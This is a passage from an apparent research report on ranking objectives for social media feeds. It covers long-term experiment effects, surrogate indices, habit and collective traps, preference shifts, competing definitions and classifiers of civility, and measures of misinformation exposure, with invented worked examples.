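Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The changes with the largest effects concerned clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years, these users were less active than others.

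YouTube made the opposite kind of change when it lowered the scores of videos that it considered trashy or similar to tabloids. Three weeks later, people were spending 0.5% less time watching. By the three-month mark, viewing had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that still had the old ranking. Anyone who judged either experiment by its first few weeks would have made the wrong choice, at least by the company's own standard of long-run activity. (Cunningham and colleagues give no size for the later effect in either case.)

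*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the search engine Bing that suggests how short-term and long-term effects can differ. Bing deliberately made its results worse for some users. At first these users put more effort into refining their searches, which was a symptom of the worse results because they were only trying to finish the same task. Over time they lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

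Such reversals seem to be rare. Most of the 26 experts at the workshop that led to the paper by Sigerson and colleagues thought the published literature overrepresents reversals because they make interesting reading. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

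This is less reassuring for the objectives discussed here. The workshop named three areas where reversals are more common: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. Ranking for civility or accuracy falls into the first. A two-month test also might not have caught Facebook's reversal, which appeared at some point between one month and two years.

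A short test may misjudge the size of an effect even when it gets the direction right. Participants said that on social media the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-term size. If the effect approaches its long-term size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

### Keeping some users on the old system

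The most direct way to measure long-term effects is a holdout, a group of users whom the company keeps on the old system for months while everyone else gets the changes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counts a holdout as long-term if it lasts at least twelve months, a length that some recent US bills would require. It says most platforms run none longer than a business quarter. During a holdout, engineers have to maintain the old version and some users miss out on improvements. A small service may not have enough users to form a useful holdout group.

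A year-long comparison is also hard to interpret. Companies often keep updating the main version during the experiment, so the result measures a year of changes together and can't show which of them helped. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction, so the long tests that exist are an unrepresentative sample, mostly of changes with moderate effects.

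Surveying users in a holdout can measure effects beyond activity. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new ranking for "meaningful social interactions" with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If half of those people were in each group, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. Any effect on that measure was therefore probably very small, although some effects may take longer than six months to develop.

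### Adding up the future

A company that knows how an effect develops still has to weigh early gains against later losses. Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, describe a method that Facebook has used in its feed. Their objective is a discounted sum:

total value = Σᵢ Σₜ Σⱼ βᵗ × lᵢₜⱼ(Rᵢₜ)

Here lᵢₜⱼ is the value, from 0 to 1, that user i gets in period t from the post in position j, and Rᵢₜ is the ranking user i sees in that period. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1, and a lower β gives later periods less weight.

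Their main example has two viewers, two producers and two periods, and each viewer sees one post per period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first producer's post is worth 0.8 to each viewer and the second's is worth 0.5. The first producer won't post again regardless of the response, but the second will if at least one viewer responds. Showing both viewers the better post gives a total of 1.6 and leaves nothing to see in the second period. Showing one viewer the second producer's post instead gives 1.3 in the first period, but both viewers then get a new post worth 0.5 in the second. At β = 0.9, that adds 0.9, for a total of 2.2.

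Lada and colleagues say the second plan is preferable when (1 + β) × 0.5 exceeds 0.8, which requires a β above 0.6. But this condition counts only the later gain to the viewer who gave up the better post. Their objective also counts the gain to the other viewer, so any β above 0.3 is enough.

The choice of β can also determine whether a change like Facebook's is good or bad. Suppose removing the clickbait term adds 4 units of value a month for six months and then subtracts 2 units a month for the next eighteen.

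| β per month | First 6 months | Next 18 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +24.0 | −36.0 | −12.0 |
| 0.97 | +22.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 | +18.7 | −9.0 | +9.7 |

Even a monthly β of 0.9 gives a month one year away only 28% of the weight of the current month. A company has financial reasons to prefer revenue now to revenue later, but those reasons don't show that a user's disappointment next year matters less than her amusement tonight. A discount factor the company uses for revenue would therefore be a poor choice for a welfare objective.

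To find out which producers respond to attention, Lada and colleagues chose 2% of producers at random and showed their posts more widely to their followers. These producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but posted only 0.19% more. The researchers then used a model to estimate which producers responded most. As a check, they split the producers by the model's most important feature and found that one group posted 1.5% more and the other 0.11% more. Facebook could then favour the more responsive producers in its ranking.

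The experiment measured how much producers posted, though the paper describes the result as "long-run user happiness". More posts improve users' welfare only if seeing them makes people better off. Lada and colleagues mention further experiments that could account for quality.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Companies that cannot wait for a long-term outcome can try to predict it. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method that combines two datasets. One, from the experiment, shows which ranking each user had and what they did in the first weeks. The other, from older records, shows what users did over a similar period and what happened to them much later.

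From the older records, the company estimates the average late outcome for each pattern of early behaviour:

surrogate index = E(Y | S, X)

Y is the late outcome, such as whether the user is still active after a year. S is the early outcomes, called surrogates, and X is what the company knew about the user beforehand. The company calculates the index, which predicts Y from S and X, for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' averages is the predicted long-term effect.

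Athey and colleagues tested this on a job training programme in California. They used employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect over nine years. The estimate was close to the measured effect, and its standard errors were 35% smaller.

The method needs random assignment, or something equivalent, and two further assumptions. The crucial one, surrogacy, is that among people with the same S and X, those who had the new ranking have the same late outcomes as those who had the old one. The other, comparability, is that early behaviour predicts the late outcome in the experiment just as it did in the older records.

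Suppose a video service tests a ranking that favours tabloid-style videos, and its only surrogate is whether a user watches a lot in the first two weeks. In older records, 80% of heavy watchers and 50% of light watchers were still active after a year. The new ranking raises the share of heavy watchers from 40% to 50%. But people come to think less of the service, so only 70% of heavy watchers and 45% of light watchers are still active after a year.

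| | Heavy watchers | Predicted to stay | Actually stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 40% | 62% | 62% |
| Tabloid ranking | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |

The index predicts a gain of 3 percentage points, but the real effect is a loss of 4.5. Surrogacy fails because early watching does not capture all of the ranking's effect on whether people stay. The company could not discover this from its two data sets, since one lacks the late outcome and the other lacks the new ranking. Athey and colleagues prove that, in general, such data cannot contradict the assumptions.

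Using more surrogates can reduce the error. In one of the paper's examples, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but clickbait advertisements raise clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a surrogate would probably help. In the video example, survey answers might also help if viewers are already disappointed in the second week.

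Differences between users can also cause errors. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases engagement among loyal users and slightly reduces it among those close to leaving. Suppose 90 loyal users each watch 10 more minutes a day, 10 users close to leaving each watch 5 fewer, and two of those 10 leave. Average watch time rises by 8.5 minutes, but the service loses two users. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one of several attempts to correct for such differences when the company hasn't recorded them.

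The workshop participants preferred simple surrogates, partly because managers distrust an index that nobody can explain. They said it is often hard to improve on an early measurement of the long-term outcome, such as daily users in the first week. They also warned that teams can game a surrogate. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and it will no longer predict day-60 activity. A company therefore needs some long experiments to check its predictions.

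### What retention leaves out

In most of these examples, the late outcome is retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. But people may return out of habit or because everyone they know is there.

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) summarise an experiment on habit and self-control that they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

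Other participants could set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. Although they weren't paid to set limits, 89% used the feature, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests that at least some doubted they would stick to their plans without it.

Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% depends on the model because nobody could observe the same people without self-control problems. The sample was not representative, and the experiment took place during the pandemic and before the boom in short videos. If the estimate is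 roughly right, a company that solved the problem would see use fall by about 31%, compared with 20% when Facebook tried a roughly chronological feed, and the change would badly fail an ordinary launch test.

Using less made people only slightly happier with their lives, as far as surveys can tell.

| Change | Effect on an index of well-being (SD) |
|---|---|
| Payment for using less, three weeks | +0.09 |
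| Optional time limits | +0.04, not significant |
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks (2020 study) | +0.09 |
| Leaving Facebook or Instagram for five more weeks (2025 study) | about +0.05 |

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. In the payment group, the improvement came mainly from better concentration, and the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not significant. If leaving a platform has such a small average effect, a change in ranking will probably have a smaller one, although some people may be affected more than the average. Allcott and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that restricting phones in schools can improve pupils' well-being, their academic results or both. But those policies cover much more than social media and change the habits of a whole school at once.

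People can use a platform too much and still benefit from it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, compared with estimated benefits of $50 billion to over $300 billion for individual platforms. Researchers usually estimate such benefits by asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays.

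Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this is the wrong comparison. They write u(1, X) for a person's benefit from using a platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for her benefit from staying off it. For a free platform, the two ways of measuring its value to a user are:

value of staying when others stay = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

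value of the platform's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

They set u(0, 0), her benefit when nobody uses the platform, to zero. If being the only one left out is unpleasant, u(0, X) is negative and the first measure is higher than the second.

They estimated both with more than 1,000 American college students, using choices that could lead to real payments. The averages below are for current users and cover four weeks without the platform.

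| Who would leave | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Would need to be paid $55 | Would need to be paid $47 |
| The user, when the other participants have also had an offer to leave | Would need to be paid $39 | Would need to be paid $37 |
| The user and all other participants at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Taken literally, the first and last rows mean that using TikTok is worth −$24 to the average user, and being off it while others use it is worth −$79. She stays because leaving alone would be worse. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. When the same researchers asked about navigation apps, where non-users aren't left out, users put a positive value on the apps' existence.

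The exact amounts call for some caution, because only about half of the people who began the surveys took part in the deactivation study. The collective departure was also to go ahead only if two thirds of a university's students joined, and participants put the chance of that at about 45% for Instagram. Asked more simply whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, according to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) in *Product market traps in social media*. TikTok looks worse than Instagram when students put a price on a month without it, but Instagram looks worse on this simpler question. On both measures, many people use a platform they would rather nobody used.

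Even in a longer experiment, retention can't establish whether users are glad the platform exists. A holdout changes the feed for some users while their friends remain on the platform, so everyone in the experiment would still lose as much by leaving on their own. High retention in both groups therefore shows only that users are better off staying than leaving without their friends.

### When the feed changes what people want

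In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, some users could immediately extend the time limits they had set for themselves, while others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes or could not extend them at all. The reason for the wait is that temptation may fade, bringing a user's choice closer to what she would have wanted in advance. A wait helps little if a feed has changed her tastes over a year, because her earlier tastes won't return in twenty minutes.

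Suppose that a service can show a new user mostly celebrity gossip or mostly science, and that what she sees affects what she later enjoys. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Her tastes | Value of a gossip post | Value of a science post |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 6 |
| After a year of gossip | 8 | 3 |
| After a year of science | 2 | 7 |
| After a year of randomly chosen posts | 4 | 6 |

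Judged by her tastes at the start, the science feed scores 6 and the gossip feed scores 2. But if the company asks how satisfied she is at the end of each year, gossip scores higher, by 8 to 7. A ranker that maximises satisfaction after a year would therefore show her gossip, and it would score higher by creating whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating such changes before a system goes live. They define some preference shifts as "safe" and train the recommender with a penalty for departing from them. Their two benchmarks are the preferences a user starts with and those she would have developed under random recommendations. In the example above, both would favour science. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer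 to these benchmarks.

Each benchmark has a drawback. Judging by initial tastes counts all learning as a loss, even when someone discovers a love of opera and is glad of it. Random recommendations avoid that problem, but they aren't neutral, because they reflect whatever creators upload. If most uploads are gossip, random posts will also teach people to like gossip. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for human preferences, so the estimates can be checked only by how well they predict behaviour.

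It can even be hard to tell whether a taste is new. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign against late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short clips that told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 am, the platform gave these clips a higher score for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% that week and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

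Luo and colleagues explain that the platform had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The clips supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more such videos. By this explanation, the campaign revealed an existing taste, but the records could look similar if the clips had created it. Either way, the system used what people watched at 3 am as its standard, and a user who had meant to be asleep by midnight would have chosen a different standard.

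After a year, a company could ask people in the holdout, who still have the old feed, to rate posts from the new one, and ask people with the new feed to rate posts from the old one. If both groups prefer the same feed, the company doesn't have to choose between their tastes. If each group prefers the feed it is used to, the company has to decide which group to believe, and collecting more ratings won't settle that.

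## Measuring civility

A civility score describes the post, while watch time, survey answers and return visits are evidence about the reader. A platform can calculate the score before anyone has reacted to the post, and the score can include harm to people other than the reader, such as someone the post insults. But the platform first has to decide what makes a post uncivil, and researchers disagree about that.

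### Good manners or respect

Everyday usage treats civility as politeness. Papacharissi (2004), in *Democracy online*, argues that this confuses two things. Politeness means following etiquette. Civility, as she defines it, means respect for the democratic traditions people share, and a heated or rude conversation need not harm those. To separate the two, coders read 268 messages from political newsgroups, an early kind of online forum. They marked a message as uncivil if the answer to any of three questions was yes:

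- Does the writer threaten democracy, for instance by proposing to overthrow an elected government?
- Does the writer attach a stereotype to someone?
- Does the writer threaten other people's rights?

A message counted as impolite if it contained name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm, shouting in capitals or similar lapses. Thirty-eight messages were uncivil and 59 were impolite, but only 17 were both. Papacharissi worries most about the messages that were uncivil but not impolite, which made up 8% of the total. One of them argued, in calm language, that gay people were not equal and so had no claim to equal treatment. Writers who had been impolite often apologised later, but those who had been uncivil never did.

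Rossini makes a similar distinction in *Beyond Incivility*, but calls a rude tone "incivility" and an attack on people's equal standing "intolerance". A comment's only problem is its tone if deleting a swear word or an insult would make it civil without changing its substance.

Here are two invented comments from an argument about voting rights:

1. "With respect, I don't think people born abroad should be allowed to vote, even once they are citizens."
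2. "What a load of crap. They're citizens, you idiot, and their votes count as much as yours."

| Measure | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papacharissi's impoliteness | Polite | Impolite |
| Papacharissi's incivility | Uncivil | Civil |
| Rossini's incivility | Civil | Uncivil |
| Rossini's intolerance | Intolerant | Tolerant |

A platform that promised to "promote civility" could demote either comment and keep its promise. (The 2019 Reddit score, which penalised words like "crap", would go with the first and third rows.)

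The difference between rudeness and intolerance is large in practice. Rossini's coders classified 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news. Out of every 1,000, about 378 were rude, 78 were intolerant and 41 were both. A ranker that demoted every rude comment would demote about 337 that were not intolerant and miss 37 of the 78 that were. It would also demote a good deal of argument. Rossini found that rudeness was more common where people disagreed, and that rude commenters were more likely to give reasons for their opinions.

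One problem with Papacharissi's alternative is that someone still has to decide which generalisations about groups threaten anybody's standing. Even mild labels such as "liberal" count under her second question, and her coders marked one message as uncivil partly because the writer called people complaining about petrol prices spoiled consumers who drove SUVs.

### Toxicity scores

Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, has been the standard tool for measuring civility for almost a decade. It mostly measures politeness. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The service has separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity.

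Jigsaw built the score by asking raters whether a given comment would be likely to make them leave, according to slides from Conversation AI, the research effort behind the service. A model trained on the answers gives any new comment a score from 0 to 1. In the slides, "Shut up. You're an idiot!" scores 0.9, which is meant to indicate that about nine in ten readers would find it toxic.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, dispute reading a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a comment is toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real site resembles. Suppose 5% of the comments on a site are toxic. In the half-and-half set, a score of 0.8 would mean odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. On the site, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones 19 to 1, so the odds fall to 4 to 19, a probability of about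 17%. A ranker that only sorted comments by toxicity would produce the same order with either probability. But a value model adds the score to predictions about likes and replies, so reading 0.8 as 80% would make the penalty almost five times too large.

The public definition is also narrower than the instructions given to raters. It requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. The assumed link between rudeness and leaving is doubtful, since Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts led people to spend less time on their feeds.

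Perspective scores text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before, so friends who insult each other for fun get the same score as enemies who use the same words. Hartmann and colleagues report that toxicity scores are a poor guide to political incivility. In one study they cite, the scores were compared with human judgements of tweets by members of the US Congress and reached an F1 of 0.33 at the best possible cut-off. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of uncivil tweets that get flagged, so a tool that achieved one third on both would score 0.33. Perspective also systematically misses veiled hatred, like that in comment 1.

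Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A platform that tracked its civility with Perspective could have reported a large improvement even if its comments had not changed.

The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw is offering no help with moving to another tool. Detoxify, the most used open tool among the possible successors that Hartmann and colleagues examined, was trained on data that Jigsaw published and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its makers warn that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer meant. OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, and the model behind it may change without users choosing a new version. Llama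 Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, take a written policy as input, so an operator can tell them to look for intolerance instead of rudeness, but the quality of the definition then depends on the policy. Some forum owners are turning to general language models, as advised in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for users of the forum software Discourse.

### Whose judgement counts

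Any civility score learned from rated examples depends on who rated them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites figures suggesting that, on average, more than a third of raters disagree with any given "toxic" label. Some of that disagreement is between social groups.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used data sets. Models trained on those data sets learned the pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets "offensive" if they were in the dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was in, the raters were significantly less likely to label it offensive, so some of the labels came from raters misjudging unfamiliar speech.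 Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested classifiers trained on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all five.

Merely naming a group could also raise a comment's toxicity score. An earlier version of Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being toxic, but the probability fell to 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*.

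A classifier can flag too much of what a group writes and too little of what others write about it, so flagging less overall would not necessarily make it fairer. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

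Gordon and colleagues propose that the designer should choose openly whose judgement counts. Their system first learns how each rater tends to label comments. The designer then sets the make-up of a jury, for example by allotting twelve seats according to characteristics such as gender, race or politics. For a new comment, the system picks raters who fit the seats, predicts how each would label it and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median.

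Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4, and an average of 2 or more counts as toxic. In the invented example below, one user greets a friend with a slur that many gay people have reclaimed, and another politely denies that gay couples are families.

| Comment | Average rating, straight jurors | Average rating, gay jurors | Jury of 10 straight and 2 gay | Jury of 6 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting with a reclaimed slur | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.33, toxic | 1.80, not toxic |
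| "Gay couples aren't real families" | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.75, not toxic | 2.25, toxic |

Both labels flip, in opposite directions, although no juror's opinion has changed. The greeting's label changes when the fifth seat goes to a gay juror. The system can find such tipping points by searching for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in a large toxicity data set, and their juries changed 14% of the labels. The researchers' system also predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a conventional classifier, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05.

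Jury learning does not establish which jury is right, and a designer who disliked a result could keep changing the jury until the result changed. A conventional classifier also has a jury, since it follows the majority of whoever happened to label its data, but jury learning at least requires someone to write down who is on the jury.

### Hostility between political opponents

A platform worried about democracy may care less about swearing than about how posts affect relations between political opponents. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, built a score for this from a survey scale that political scientists use to measure eight anti-democratic attitudes. The table summarizes a survey question for each attitude. The paper's list appears to attach three of the questions to the wrong attitudes, so the table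 matches them by meaning. The last column shows how well post ratings from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, agreed with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Attitude | Survey question, in short | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | How do you rate the other party's supporters? | 0.81 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Should your party reject an election it loses? | −0.09 |
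| Support for partisan violence | Is violence justified if the other party wins more races? | 0.73 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Would you vote for a candidate who rejects lost elections? | 0.32 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Should the parties' representatives work together? | 0.69 |
| Social distrust | Can you trust most people? | 0.61 |
| Social distance | Would you be comfortable with close friends from the other party? | 0.69 |
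| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Was the other side's president lawfully elected? | 0.51 |

The survey measures people, so two of the researchers first wrote rules for rating posts by how much each would promote these attitudes in its readers. A post gets 1 to 3 points for each of the eight attitudes, for a total of 8 to 24. They then gave GPT-4 the same rules, one attitude at a time. Each prompt defines the attitude, lists what to look for and asks for a rating and a reason. On 200 test posts, GPT-4's totals correlated with the human totals at 0.75.

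The rule for the second attitude shows how easily a measure of civility can end up scoring rudeness again. A post scores 3 if it supports an undemocratic practice and contains both partisan name-calling and emotional or exaggerated language. It scores 2 if it supports no such practice but contains either name-calling or emotional or exaggerated language, and 1 if it does none of these things. A calm proposal to ignore an election result fits none of these cases, while a furious defence of the result would get a 2. The rule therefore misses the polite incivility that Papacharissi found most alarming. It is also the rule on which GPT-4 and the human raters agreed no better than chance.

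Jia and colleagues tested the human ratings on 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans, most of whom read a mock feed of 60 political posts. People whose feed placed high-scoring posts at the bottom were about 5 degrees less hostile to the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people whose feed was ranked by engagement (0.25 standard deviations). A second experiment using GPT-4's ratings produced an effect of the same size. Support for undemocratic practices did not change. The new feed also did not do measurably better than a chronological one, and the least hostile group had seen no feed. The first experiment is therefore stronger evidence against ranking political posts by engagement than for this particular score.

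### Ten days on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the eight attitudes to real feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 US election campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and reordered it within about three seconds.

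A language model picked out the political posts and counted how many of the eight attitudes each one expressed. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. These made up about a third of the political posts and 10.6% of everything participants saw. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

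| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, 0–100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0–100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, 0–100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth were small and the estimates imprecise. Showing fewer hostile posts could plausibly have raised warmth by anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. Nobody knows whether the change in warmth would last, and the effects on emotions had already faded by the final survey.

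The threshold of four is itself a judgement, because it gives every attitude equal weight. A post that expressed support for violence and none of the other seven attitudes would score 1 and keep its place in the ranking. Comment 1, which attacks the rights of immigrants and has little to do with either party, probably would too.

Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on engagement and suggest that any real effect would be small, but their figures make that less certain. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Those are drops of 38% and 16%. With more hostile posts, both rates were higher than in the control group. The experiment was too small to distinguish such differences from chance, but a company with launch tests as sensitive as TikTok's would not consider them negligible.

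### Credit for good conduct

If a civility score only penalises bad behaviour, comments that say nothing score highest. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used experimental Perspective classifiers that detect good qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of their rankers ordered posts by the average of these scores, and another also subtracted the average of scores for negative qualities such as insult, identity attack and moral outrage. They call the good qualities "bridging" attributes, although the classifiers score only the text and don't measure whether people on both sides approve of it.

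The table adds two replies to the argument about voting, with invented scores.

| Comment | Compassion | Curiosity | Reasoning | Average of the three | Average of negative scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Polite, against equal votes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2. Rude, for equal votes | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 3. "My wife waited nine years for her vote. Why does it bother you?" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
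| 4. "OK." | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ranking by the negative scores alone puts "OK." first. Both of the other methods put comment 3 first, which seems a clear improvement. But the scores for good qualities don't distinguish between the first two comments, and subtracting the negative scores puts the polite attack on equal rights above the rude defence of them. Only a classifier that recognised comment 1 as an attack on a group would change that. Averaging can also rank a vague expression of sympathy above a careful argument that lacks warmth.

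### Justified anger

Critics of civility norms object that these norms favour people who have little to be angry about. Rossini notes that those in power have used complaints about incivility to delegitimise protests and silence minorities. A ranking system that penalises moral outrage would mark down an angry post by someone describing being beaten by the police, whether or not the anger is warranted. Scores for partisan hostility partly share this problem, since the rules that Jia and colleagues wrote count emotional language against a post.

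In the experiment on X, ranking hostile posts lower cut exposure to them by 91.2%. The posts remained in the feed, but hardly anyone scrolled far enough to see them. For an author who hopes to reach strangers, a drop that large is close to removal, although the usual defense of downranking is that it does not remove posts. Downranking is also harder to notice than removal. Across all groups, including those whose feeds stayed the same, 74.2% of participants reported no effect on their experience.

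An experiment with mock feeds by Jia and colleagues suggests why demotion attracts so little protest. In one version, they blurred hostile posts behind a warning that readers could click away. In another, they replaced the posts with friendlier ones. The warnings made people feel that the platform threatened free speech, but the replacements did not, even though they were a much stronger intervention. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that users accept what a ranker does.

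A better reply is that every ranking puts someone's posts lower, and that abuse at the top of a feed also silences people. The groups that Kumar and colleagues found most likely to call comments toxic include some of those whose anger the critics want to protect. Whether a civility term helps these groups depends largely on the mistakes its classifier makes. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the inoffensive posts in one dialect and 10% in another, and each flagged post loses 91% of its views. If posts otherwise get equal numbers of views, writers in the first dialect lose 4.6% of the views on their inoffensive posts and writers in the second lose 9.1%, which the platform could calculate but the writers could not.

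## Measuring exposure to misinformation

A classifier can judge from a comment's text whether it is rude, but whether a post is false depends on facts outside the post. A measure of exposure also has to count how often people saw it. The result is usually a fraction:

exposure = views of misinformation ÷ all views in the chosen total

The designer has to choose a rule for labelling misinformation, decide what counts as a view, and choose the total to compare misinformation views with. Changing the labelling rule or the total can change measured exposure more than tenfold.

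### One feed, five answers

Suppose that a user's feed has 1,000 views in a week, and that 200 of them are of posts about news, health or politics. Those 200 include the following (all invented):

- 10 views of posts that link to websites with low ratings. Three of the linked articles are false and seven are accurate.
- 4 views of posts without links that repeat a claim fact-checkers have rated false. One of these posts, which the user saw twice, has a crowd note, a correction that other users wrote and approved.
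- 60 views of a true story in a reputable newspaper about a man who died soon after a vaccination. The headline hints that the vaccine killed him, but nobody has established that it did.

| Rule for misinformation | Views that count | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to a low-rated website | 10 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Repeats a claim rated false | 4 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Has a crowd note | 2 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
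| Experts find a false claim | 7 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Experts find it false or misleading | 67 | 6.7% | 33.5% |

Rating whole websites takes little work, because one rating covers everything a site publishes. The 2019 Reddit test derived its ratings from verdicts on a few pages per site. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) notes that site ratings can overstate exposure to false content, since only part of what untrustworthy sites publish is false. Some of the studies it reviews used a list of 490 untrustworthy websites, and another used assessments of 3,592 websites by the rating company NewsGuard. The results were broadly consistent across these methods. That is some evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of validity, because people who compile lists may rely on the same fact-checkers.

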